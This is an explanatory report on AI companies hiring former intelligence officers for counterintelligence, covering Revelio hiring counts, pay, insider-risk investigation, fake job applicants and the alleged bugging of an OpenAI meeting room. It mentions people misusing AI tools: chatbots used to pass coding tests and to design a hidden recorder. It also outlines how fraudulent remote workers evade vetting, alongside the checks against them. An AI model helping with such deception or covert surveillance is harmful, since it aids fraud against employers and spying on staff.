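# AI companies' hiring of former intelligence officers to counter espionage

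## What AI companies are protecting, and from whom

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying by a foreign state or another organisation. In the past few years, AI companies have taken it up and sought to hire former officers of the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Three American companies appear most often in the reporting: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Nvidia, which designs the chips that most large AI models run on.

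### The press reports

On 12 November 2026 Reuters published figures on counterintelligence hiring at AI companies. Its reporters had compiled them from the data of Revelio Labs, which estimates hiring, pay and job roles from public employment data. Two days later *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) repeated the figures in the business magazine Fortune, including an estimate of 33 such hires at Anthropic so far that year. The article also drew on a Fortune colleague's interview with Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative.

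The Financial Times followed on 24 November with a long article on how the largest technology companies are responding to state espionage. The technology news site The Next Web summarized it the same day in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). On 2 December the New York Times published its own investigation, which the Indian news agency IANS condensed in *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

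The three main pieces of original reporting rest on different kinds of evidence. Reuters had a dataset. Ma's article and Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about the rush to hire mole-catchers, use the same dataset, so the three reports count as one piece of evidence. According to Constantin, the Financial Times relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, which is hard for an outsider to check. The New York Times, according to IANS, interviewed over 20 people, including security specialists, company staff and former police and prosecution officials, and also drew on court records, which outsiders can inspect. The secondary reports add some material of their own. Huxiu goes through the companies' job advertisements line by line, and Constantin quotes Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

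Concern about espionage against AI companies predates the Nvidia affair. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Nearly a month before the Reuters story, The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) described counterintelligence training at OpenAI and other companies, including lessons on honey traps, which are romantic or sexual approaches made to obtain information or influence.

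AI companies may be hiring former intelligence officers to win government contracts as well as to counter espionage. *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026), from the French trade publication Intelligence Online, links the hiring to sales. With the AI giants' share prices looking unstable, contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies become more attractive, and people who used to work there know how to win them. A former CIA officer at an AI company could be working on counterespionage, sales or both, and the job title will not always make clear which.

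### What a thief would want

US law treats information as a trade secret if it has value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Security measures therefore serve a legal purpose as well as a practical one, since a company that never guarded its files will struggle to convince a court that they were secret. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to the Financial Times article that Constantin summarises.

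The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can also train away its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the size of their best models, but a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Getting the files onto the drive is hard, because they sit on guarded servers in the developer's or a cloud provider's data centres, and few employees have any reason to copy them whole. The thief would then need a rack of expensive chips to run the model. The copy also loses value once a better model comes out, which at the current pace takes months.

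AI companies are also protecting their training methods. These include the choice of data, the order of the training stages, the settings that worked and the many that did not, which are probably just as useful to a competitor. Much of this fits in a few pages or a conversation, and researchers remember it and discuss it in chat channels all day. According to Huxiu, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI staff forum in early 2023 and took details of how the company's technology was designed, but did not reach the systems that store and train the models. Stealing a good idea early may be more useful than stealing a finished model later. William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point in Winton and Jarvie's *China’s spy network in the Golden State*, saying that Silicon Valley matters to China because it gives access to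 existing technologies and "also to innovations at their earliest stages".

Computing infrastructure means the hardware and software that make many thousands of chips work together as one machine. The knowledge of how to build it is bulkier than a training recipe, and is spread across design documents and the teams that wrote them at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developers. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI infrastructure, according to the Justice Department, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. A company that cannot buy as many advanced chips as it wants can use such documents to get more work out of the chips it has.

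Nvidia and its competitors own their chip designs, and a short chain of suppliers holds the secrets of making chips. These suppliers include ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The layout of a leading processor describes tens of billions of transistors across many files. A stolen layout is of limited use without a factory able to build the chip, so the manufacturing secrets may be the more tempting target. In a government-funded study, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies rated the Dutch semiconductor industry at very high risk of Chinese interference, above the maritime and aerospace industries. The Centre also called for stricter vetting (checks on a person's identity, history and ties before or during employment) at sites like ASML's, according to *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference* (James, 2026).

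Product plans, pay and internal deliberations take up almost no storage space, and many people know them. A competitor can use them to time a launch or outbid the company for a researcher, and an intelligence service can use them to work out whom to approach. They also tend to be stored in software that the company did not write. Cathedral, a security firm in Anthropic's programme for finding weaknesses, targeted the outside products Anthropic used for personnel, customer records and IT, rather than Anthropic's own systems. Huxiu reports that in under 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent reached meeting minutes, salaries, job offers and chat messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that the test reached a "limited" set of systems and no model weights or code.

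The last item is knowledge of a company's dealings with government, including what it has told officials about its models, what it is selling to the military, and what rules it expects. Executives, lawyers and policy staff have this knowledge, and so do people at think tanks who never signed a secrecy agreement with any AI company. Stan reported in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026) that the security firm Proofpoint found a China-aligned group impersonating a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Huang would also have been a rich source of such knowledge. According to Ma, he kept his access to President Trump and senior officials even while the intelligence agencies were raising alarms about his relationship.

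No company or prosecutor has reported the loss of model weights in any of these incidents. The known and suspected losses are documents, design details and conversations, all of which ordinary employees handle every day. This partly explains why companies that already employed many security engineers also sought people who used to run or catch spies.

### What counterintelligence adds

Cybersecurity keeps unauthorised people out of computers and networks, whoever they are and whatever they want. It is much less effective against an engineer who opens files with his own password and describes them to a friend. A counterintelligence investigator asks who would want the files, which employees could supply them, and whether anyone has recently shown interest in those employees. The two kinds of work overlap a good deal, and the investigator jobs Huxiu describes at OpenAI and Anthropic involve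 many hours of searching computer logs.

Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on executive protection for Huang in its 2026 financial year, according to Huxiu, but this covered his physical safety and had no bearing on the affair. Tuddenham (2026), in *Bodyguards aren't enough*, cited Huang's resignation as a reason to train chief executives in counterintelligence. O'Neill's interview gives an idea of what they would learn. He said an approach rarely opens with a request for secrets and may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The warning signs Ma relays include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep things quiet. One difficulty with this method is that plenty of honest courtships and sales pitches would also show one or two of these signs.

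A leak investigation, by contrast, begins after information has got out and is meant to identify who passed it on. The recipient may be a journalist or an outside researcher with no connection to any government. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 after such an investigation. The company says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, but the researchers deny leaking. The distinction is an uneasy one for employees because a security team can use the same tools to find spies and whistleblowers.

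The companies divide counterintelligence work into insider risk and threat intelligence. Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access harms the organisation, whether on purpose, under pressure or by mistake. The definition is broad, and most of the people it covers have done nothing wrong. For example, an engineer whose relatives abroad receive a visit from the security police is an insider risk, as is a manager who sends a file to the wrong address. Threat intelligence is the study of outside groups that may attack, including their methods and likely targets.

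Anthropic has advertised one post for outside threats and another for insider risk. According to Huxiu, the threat-intelligence engineer tracks hostile groups, especially those that target AI developers and cloud servers, analyzes their malware and phishing sites, and uses the findings to write rules for detecting them inside Anthropic's systems. The insider-risk investigator handles alerts about staff and conducts what the advertisement calls sensitive interviews, but also judges outside threats to employees. The two teams need each other's information because a researcher's large download looks like ordinary work until someone learns that the recruiter who has been writing to her works for a foreign service.

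### The suspected collectors

According to IANS's summary of New York Times reporting, the threat comes from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states, and corporate competitors. The public evidence is much stronger against some of them than others.

The evidence is strongest for China. It includes the Ding verdict, which an FBI official called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, named China-linked hackers as the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, so its ranking deserves some caution, though it is consistent with the court record. Hannas lists China's aims as faster technological development, less dependence on foreign suppliers and leadership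 in fields such as AI.

In the Russian case, which has not reached a verdict, federal prosecutors unveiled charges on 18 November against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian. They accuse him of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, fraud and interstate stalking. His alleged target was Palantir, which supplies data software to the US military. According to *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), prosecutors allege that D'iu tried to photograph employees' screens in coffee shops, followed one woman for nearly 30 miles, and placed a laptop near the company so that his handlers could remotely collect information from nearby staff. The FBI says it recovered a notebook with ten employees' addresses and notes on their strengths and weaknesses. If the allegations are true, much of the operation involved learning about people, presumably as a step towards something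 else.

The evidence for Gulf involvement is weaker. It rests on the case of a former OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, who has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations in an executive meeting room. Ma reports that the Justice Department alleged he was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, but prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any foreign government. Anthropic told investors in its filing that corporate competitors, like state-backed actors, could put pressure on its staff. Companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that any competitor has tried this.

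State and commercial spying can be hard to tell apart. Under US law, stealing a trade secret is a crime in any case, and it becomes economic espionage when the thief means to benefit a foreign government or its agents. The copied files look the same either way, so prosecutors have to prove what the thief intended. The San Francisco jury convicted Ding of both offences. The same documents can be useful both to a government that wants to stop relying on foreign chips and to a domestic company that wants to sell chips. Companies can also acquire some of the same knowledge lawfully. California voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a company can hire a rival's researcher and gain years of experience, provided the researcher leaves the trade secrets behind. Courts decide case by case where experience ends and a trade secret begins.

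AI companies do not always ask the authorities to find out who was behind a break-in. After the 2023 forum break-in, OpenAI's executives concluded that the hacker had no link to a foreign government. They told staff about the break-in that April but did not tell the public or the police, so the conclusion was the company's alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the break-in that the company was doing far too little to keep foreign powers from stealing its secrets.

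## How many counterintelligence staff have been hired, and at what pay

Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI did too little, and the number of specialists a company hires is a rough measure of whether it now does more. According to the Revelio counts in Ma's article, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by about 12 November, OpenAI 22 and Nvidia 16, a total of 71.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to about 12 November | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 |
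|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI together made 23 hires in 2025 and 55 in 2026. Anthropic's hiring also sped up, since its count had grown only 1.6-fold between 2024 and 2025. Ma gives no earlier figure for Nvidia, so it is unclear whether its 16 hires were an increase.

Most of the 71 were probably hired before the arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room. The arrest came about a month before Reuters published its figures, and recruiting an investigator usually takes weeks or months, so few of the hires can have been a response to it.

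The 2026 counts also stop about seven weeks before the end of the year. If the companies kept hiring at the same rate, Anthropic would end the year at 38, OpenAI at 25 and Nvidia at 18. Anthropic's multiple would rise from 2.4 to 2.7, and OpenAI's from 2.4 to 2.8. The true totals may be slightly higher still, because people often update their online profiles some time after starting a job.

### People or advertisements

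Later reports differ on what Reuters counted. Ma writes that Anthropic "has hired 33 employees". Huxiu uses *zhaopin*, a Chinese word that can mean either recruitment or a job advertisement, and its opening summary mentions a surge in posts. That summary also dates Anthropic's figure of nine to 2023, while the body of the article gives 2024, so Huxiu's wording is weak evidence of what Reuters meant.

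Revelio Labs could have supplied either kind of figure. According to the University of Toronto's *Understanding the Revelio Labs Datasets*, it keeps headcounts, arrivals and departures in one dataset and job advertisements in another. It collects the advertisements from job boards and more than 350,000 company websites. It also uses past trends for the company, role and location to predict how many hires an advertisement will lead to.

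The number of job advertisements doesn't show how many people were hired, because a company can hire five people through one advertisement, or advertise for months and hire nobody. In November, for example, OpenAI was still looking for a senior security investigator and Anthropic for a threat-intelligence engineer, so those two advertisements would not count as hires.

Ma's reading is more likely. The Fortune article links to the Reuters story and describes both Anthropic and Nvidia as hiring people, not posting vacancies. But for OpenAI, Ma writes only that "hiring" jumped, which could mean either hires or vacancies. It seems reasonable to treat the 71 as probable hires, though fewer people may actually be at work.

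### How Revelio assigns people to roles

Revelio Labs' *Company Overview* lists two main problems with data from public profiles and job advertisements: companies use job titles inconsistently, and people with public profiles are not a representative sample of all workers.

Revelio Labs compares job titles by the work people do. It takes descriptions of that work from CVs, online profiles and the "responsibilities" sections of job advertisements. The company says it uses these descriptions to represent each title mathematically, ignoring words such as "senior" and "principal", so that it can calculate the distance between any two titles. Titles for jobs with similar activities are close together.

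Revelio Labs then sorts the titles into occupations. It starts with each title in its own group and merges groups one step at a time. The sooner it stops, the more occupations there are and the narrower they are. Revelio also updates the groups periodically, so a person's listed occupation could change even if their job doesn't.

This method does not suit counterintelligence well. Insider-risk investigators search computer logs much as cybersecurity analysts do, so a broad grouping would probably count the two together. Reuters or Revelio may instead have searched for a keyword such as "counterintelligence", which would include an engineer who mentions it in passing and miss an investigator who never uses the word. Ma and Huxiu do not list the job titles included in the counts.

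A job title can reveal little about the work. According to Ma, ASML advertised for an intelligence officer in Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. An intelligence officer at a company might track spies, but might equally study political risks or threats to local offices. ASML is not among the three companies in the count, but its advertisement suggests that the chip industry's suppliers also want such staff.

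The sampling problem may be worse for this group than for most, because someone who spent 20 years at the CIA may have a vague online profile or none at all. For its national employment statistics, Revelio removes duplicate profiles, adjusts for late reporting and reweights the results to resemble the whole US workforce, according to Revelio Labs' *RPLS Methodology*. Reweighting can work well for millions of people, but it helps little in counting a few dozen specialists at one company.

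The counts also don't show how many former intelligence officers these companies employ, because they classify people by current job. Some of the 71 may have come from the police, a bank or another technology company, while a former CIA official hired to win government contracts, the kind of hire Intelligence Online describes, would probably be counted under sales. The number of former intelligence officers could therefore be higher or lower than the count. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own staff, but gives no numbers.

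### What would change the result

With numbers this small, misclassifying a few people would greatly change the measured increase. Suppose that five of Anthropic's 2026 hires belonged in ordinary cybersecurity, and that Revelio had missed five counterintelligence hires in 2025. The correct counts would then be 19 and 28, a 1.5-fold increase instead of 2.4-fold. At OpenAI, three errors of each kind would give 12 and 19, a 1.6-fold increase. If the same number of errors ran in the opposite direction, the counts would be 6 and 25, a more than fourfold increase.

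Random errors seem unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's increase, since that would take about ten errors in each year. But the errors may not be random, because as counterintelligence becomes a fashionable label, people doing much the same work as before may start using it on their profiles, which would inflate the later counts. The increase is probably real, but the exact multiple deserves little weight.

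The companies' overall growth is a bigger difficulty, because a company that hires more people in every role will also hire more investigators, even if it is no more worried about spies than before. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that advertisements for go-to-market roles, such as sales, increased quickly, so security was not the only department expanding.

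Ma and Huxiu do not compare the counts with total hiring. If, hypothetically, Anthropic hired 1,000 people in 2025 and 2,360 in 2026, counterintelligence would account for 1.4% of hires in both years. Its share rose only if total hiring in 2026 was less than about 2.4 times the 2025 total.

Adding up the hires gives an estimate of each team's size, which can be compared with company headcount. If Anthropic had no counterintelligence staff before 2024 and none have left since, its team grew from 23 at the end of 2025 to 56 in November 2026. That is also a 2.4-fold increase, so the team's share of the company rose only if the total workforce grew more slowly. If OpenAI had no such staff before 2025 and none have left since, its team grew from 9 to 31, or 3.4-fold. That growth figure is probably too high, because OpenAI was already advertising for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024.

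Nvidia is much larger, with about 36,000 staff in early 2025, so its 16 hires amount to roughly one for every 2,250 employees. Sixteen people cannot watch a workforce of that size very closely, but Nvidia may already have had a team, so the ratio does not show that it neglects the problem.

### What the jobs pay

According to Revelio, most salaries for counterintelligence roles at AI companies fall between $200,000 and $500,000. The headline of Ma's article refers to companies paying "former spooks $500,000", the top of that range.

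The job advertisements that Huxiu describes give a better idea of the pay. OpenAI offered a senior investigator base pay of $230,400 to $500,000, plus shares and a bonus. Anthropic offered a threat-intelligence engineer $320,000 to $405,000, and even the top of that range is well below the headline figure. The midpoints of both ranges are close to $365,000.

These figures are offers, and the companies have not published what they actually paid. California requires most employers to state a pay range in job ads, and a wide range leaves room to negotiate. Online profiles rarely mention pay, and Revelio Labs includes "salary predictions" in its data, so some of the figures behind the $200,000 to $500,000 range may be model estimates.

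OpenAI appears to offer much higher pay for this work than it did in early 2024, but much of the difference reflects a more senior job. In early 2024 the company offered an insider-risk investigator $140,000 to $275,000, and the top of the new range is 82% higher. The earlier post required three years of experience and the new one requires eight, so the two advertisements cannot show how much pay has risen for someone with the same experience.

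Huxiu also reports that top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million a year. That figure includes shares, while the advertised ranges cover only base pay. It is also for people who run whole departments, and Huxiu does not limit it to AI companies. An investigator with a base salary of $350,000 might earn far more in total, depending on the size of the share grant and the later share price.

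Huxiu writes "a million a year" in its headline without naming a currency. A million yuan is roughly $140,000, at about seven yuan to the dollar, and everyone in Revelio's main range earns more than that. If the figure is in dollars, only the security chiefs would earn that much.

These salaries are large for people leaving government. The general pay scale for US federal employees stops a little below $200,000, about where the AI companies' range begins. The cost to the companies is modest. All 71 hires would cost between $14 million and $36 million a year in base pay, at $200,000 to $500,000 each. Nvidia's 16 would cost between $3.2 million and $8 million, compared with the nearly $4 million it spent protecting Huang.

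### The reported shortage of candidates

Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent and president of the security firm Insite Risk Management, told Reuters that demand "outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". He is well placed to see who is hiring, but he also has an interest in the claim, because a shortage of in-house staff benefits firms that sell security advice.

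Huxiu reports Falkenberg as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic still cannot find people despite the high pay. But in the remarks Ma quotes, Falkenberg said that AI companies had "snapped up a lot of security talent", which suggests that they are managing to hire and that any shortage may fall mainly on employers who cannot match their offers.

Good evidence of a shortage would include vacancies that stay open for months, rising pay for the same job, or employers lowering their requirements. The open posts at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with a shortage, but every growing company has vacancies. OpenAI has made its requirements stricter since 2024, which a company short of applicants would be unlikely to do.

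There are many former intelligence and law enforcement officers. The FBI alone employs more than 30,000 people, and the three AI companies made only 71 hires in more than ten months. But the combination of skills in the advertisements is probably rare. OpenAI wants its senior investigator to have eight years of investigations experience, hold a US government security clearance and write complex searches of security data. Anthropic wants an engineer who knows a particular state-backed or criminal hacking group in depth and can write software good enough for everyday use. Plenty of former officers could meet half of either description, so a company willing to train them, or to split the work between two people, would have many more candidates.

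## How Anthropic vets applicants and tracks hostile groups

Anthropic was advertising for insider-risk investigators and threat-intelligence engineers months before the reports in autumn 2026 that someone had bugged an OpenAI meeting room. Job boards listed Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* (2026) from 3 February and its *Security Engineer* (2026) from April.

According to Constantin's summary, the Financial Times calls the investigators' work "internal risk". Some of the recruits came from US intelligence agencies, but the advertisements do not require that background. Neither advertisement calls for the security clearance that OpenAI wants from its senior investigator, and the one for investigators lists government or defence work only as an optional extra, so a fraud investigator from a bank could plausibly get that job.

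### Watching groups outside the company

The engineer works mainly with information about earlier attacks, which, according to Anthropic's advertisement, comes from companies that sell it, public research, governments and trusted contacts at other companies. Applicants need five years' experience and an existing network of such contacts. A former intelligence officer may well have the network but is still barred from using secrets learned in government.

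Much of this information consists of indicators of compromise, which are traces an attacker has left elsewhere, such as a web address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The engineer writes software that compares them with records from Anthropic's systems and raises an alert when one matches. These rules quickly become outdated, because an attacker can register a new web address in minutes, and changing a single byte of a file changes its fingerprint. A rule based on behaviour, such as a program collecting saved passwords and sending them to an unfamiliar server, is harder to evade but probably produces more false alarms.

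The engineer also searches for intruders who haven't set off an alert. The engineer picks a group, learns how it usually moves through a network, and looks for that pattern in records from laptops, cloud servers, login systems and rented online software. If the group tends to steal logins, the engineer might look for accounts that were active in two distant countries within an hour.

At Anthropic, "threat intelligence" also refers to the work of a team that finds and stops hostile groups using Claude to attack others, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at the company for work against misuse of AI, including a post on radiological and nuclear harms. These employees protect the public from some of Claude's users rather than protecting Anthropic from spies, so including them in a count of counterintelligence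 hires would make it too high.

### Investigating people inside it

According to Anthropic's insider-risk advertisement, investigators run cases from start to finish and use three kinds of monitoring software. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs from across the company so investigators can search them together. Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks for sensitive files leaving by email, upload or portable drive. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software compares each account's activity with its usual pattern and flags departures, such as an engineer opening the files of a team he has never worked with.

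The advertisement calls for five to eight years of experience in insider risk or corporate investigations and three to five years of investigative interviewing. Another version, Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence*, calls for at least eight years of the first and at least five of the second, for the same pay of $245,000 to $305,000. The midpoint of that range is about a quarter below the engineer's, probably because the engineer must also write software that runs every day.

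The advertisements list duties but not the procedure. A hypothetical case shows how the duties fit together. Another AI company warns Anthropic that a state-backed group is sending researchers fake conference invitations that carry malware. The threat-intelligence engineer searches Anthropic's email records and finds that six people received the invitation and one opened it. Two days later, the behaviour software reports that this person's account copied several hundred design documents at three in the morning.

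Hackers may control the researcher's account, or she may be copying documents for someone else or working to a deadline. An investigator can narrow this down by checking whether the copying came from her usual laptop and whether her project needed those documents. If the cause is still unclear, he consults the legal and personnel departments and interviews her. Interviewing her early would warn her if she is stealing documents, but waiting may leave hackers in control of the account. Suspending the account first limits the damage, though she might lose a day's work if she is innocent.

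Investigators also watch for outside threats to employees, which may not involve espionage. Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic buys risk alerts from a company called Samdesk and has increased its monitoring of domestic opponents. His article is critical of Anthropic, but it draws on a podcast interview with two of Anthropic's security managers.

Other critics think Anthropic promises too little protection against insiders. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, includes an accusation that the company quietly weakened its commitment to strong insider protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The accusation is about written commitments, which a company can weaken even while hiring more investigators.

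### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share sales. Its risk factors section describes what could make the shares worth less.

According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in its filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join, though Constantin, who paraphrases this part of the filing, describes it only as a possibility.

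The difference matters because investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits something important. The website The State of AI describes risk factors as a legal representation of what management believes could go wrong. US courts have also allowed suits against companies that described something that had already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic therefore had good reason to disclose any false applicants it knew of, and little reason to invent them. The SEC does not vouch for the filing, whose cover states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

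Even so, the filing is good evidence that people have applied to Anthropic under false identities. It is unclear how many did so, whether Anthropic hired any of them, and whether a government sent them.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly. Huxiu reports that Michael Evanoff, chief security officer at the security company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, recommends that companies whose work affects national security check backgrounds, finances and social media, and use lie-detector tests where necessary. It is unclear whether Anthropic goes that far.

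### How a false applicant gets hired

The best-documented cases involve North Korean remote workers. US officials estimate that such schemes have brought in $250 million to $600 million a year worldwide since 2018, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates*. The salary is usually the main aim, but a sponsored article in GovTech reports a belief that some workers also want source code and trade secrets. These cases show how the deception works, but they are not evidence that North Korea targeted Anthropic.

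The worker first needs an identity. Okta's *The North Korean on your payroll* describes one worker who used real people's LinkedIn profiles to get through reference checks and another who used stolen identities. Okta linked more than 130 such workers to over 6,500 interviews, or about 50 each. The company sells login and identity software, so it benefits from concern about the problem, but court cases describe similar methods. Anthropic's application form requires a LinkedIn profile or a CV, and a false applicant could easily supply either.

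In 2022 the FBI warned of applicants who disguised their voices at the next stage, the interview, possibly with AI, as Lauver (2022) reported in *IC3 issues warning on deepfake use in remote work applications*. A more skilled person may also take the interview in the applicant's place, which Built In's *How to Spot — and Stop — Fake Job Applicants* calls using a proxy candidate. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to pass coding tests and then do the job.

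A background check can fail because it often examines the wrong person. If the applicant has stolen the identity of an American with a clean record, the check finds that record. Lauver reports, however, that some employers' checks caught stolen personal details before the applicant started work.

The employer then sends a laptop to an address in the United States. Christina Chapman, of Arizona, kept such laptops running at home so that workers abroad could control them and appear to be in the United States. Foley's *Laptop Farms Highlight Identity Fraud Risks Of Remote Work* (2026) reports that the scheme brought in more than $17 million and caused millions of dollars in income to be falsely reported under the stolen names. Chapman pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a federal court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Accomplices may also open the bank accounts that receive the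 wages.

| Deception | Check that can catch it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed LinkedIn profile | Call former employers on independently found numbers | They confirm only that the real person worked there |
| Altered voice or stand-in at interview | Interview in person, then compare with the person who starts work | The stand-in also turns up on the first day |
| Stolen identity | Compare an identity document with the applicant's face in person | The document is a good forgery |
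| Laptop sent to an accomplice | Hand it over at the office | An accomplice collects it |
| Remote control from abroad | Monitor the laptop for remote-control tools and unusual connections | The worker controls it through an attached device |
| Accomplice's bank account | Compare the account holder's name with the employee's | The account is in the stolen name |

Checks after hiring can catch what pre-hire vetting misses. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. Its security software raised an alert when the worker's new laptop began loading malware, and the company said the worker had obtained no data.

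Anthropic expects staff to spend at least 25% of their time in one of its offices. This would make a laptop farm much harder to run, though the advertisements do not describe it as a security measure. A worker in Pyongyang would need a stand-in who could come in regularly and discuss the work with colleagues. Neither the rule nor any check in the table would help against a spy who applied under his own name.

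*Deepfake Employees Are Here*, a guide by the law firm Miller Nash, advises employers who confirm that an employee is fake to dismiss the person immediately, end all their computer access, search for sabotage and report the case to the police. Cutting off access before telling the employee would be sensible, since a few minutes may be enough to copy or delete files.

### The advisory council

In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council. According to Constantin, its members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former senator. Huxiu also names Dave Luber, the NSA's former cybersecurity director.

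The council members advise Anthropic, while engineers and investigators do the daily work. Cohen can explain how a foreign service might choose whom to approach, and Luber how a state might break into a network. Their advice protects Anthropic only if its staff act on it, for example by writing a detection rule, restricting access to a file or warning an employee. There is no public evidence that council members handle alerts or read personnel files.

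The council may deal mainly with matters other than espionage. Its full name is the National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, and Boguslaw reports that Anthropic has been hiring for "national security sales". A company that wants government customers has reasons besides espionage to consult a former senator, so the members' experience is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its secrets.

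### The supplier test

Vetting staff does not protect information held in other companies' software. For example, meeting notes and pay data were exposed in a test by Cathedral, a startup whose founders used to work for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises the Washington Post's report on the test. The Post had seen a draft of Cathedral's findings.

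Anthropic says the systems the researchers entered held some business contact details and basic user account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude. The figure of under 12 hours comes from Cathedral. Anthropic says the researchers had already spent several days attacking its own software without success, so the figure may cover only the successful part of the work.

Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It has found no sign that anyone else used the weaknesses. The monitoring seems to have worked to some extent, though the researchers still reached the data first.

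In its draft, Cathedral described the test as a wake-up call for American companies, because flaws in ordinary business software had been enough to get inside one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

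Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He said the researchers had found a serious problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view deserves more weight than either company's, although Cognition sells a coding agent that competes with Anthropic's. By 3 November, OpenAI had hired Cathedral to help secure its own systems, according to *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026).

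## The hidden recorder at OpenAI and the company's security department

By the time news broke that OpenAI had hired Cathedral, the company was also dealing with the alleged bugging of a meeting room. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked at OpenAI as an engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in a room used for executive meetings. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

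### What the complaint alleges

A federal court in San Francisco unsealed the criminal complaint on 13 October. A complaint sets out what investigators believe and why, without input from the defence. The Department of Justice's press release, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), summarised it the same day. Its headline presents the installation as fact, although the text attributes it to the complaint.

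Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. His LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). The FBI alleges in an affidavit that around mid-August 2026 he began asking an AI agent available to OpenAI staff which meeting rooms held six or more people, which ones hosted important meetings, and where external partners usually met (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*).

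Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to design a hidden recorder. The complaint does not charge her. The FBI attributes the prompts to Alfozan partly because the account referred to his own chatbot account and shared identifiers and internet addresses with it. Shared addresses suggest both accounts were used in the same place but don't show who was typing. Prosecutors will probably need other evidence to connect him to the prompts.

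The prompts included requests for a continuous recorder with an encrypted memory card, live listening and voice-activated recording. One request was for a "power-only" USB connection, which would let the recorder draw power from a television without exchanging data with it, presumably so that no message appeared on the screen. Other prompts mentioned a second and a third unit.

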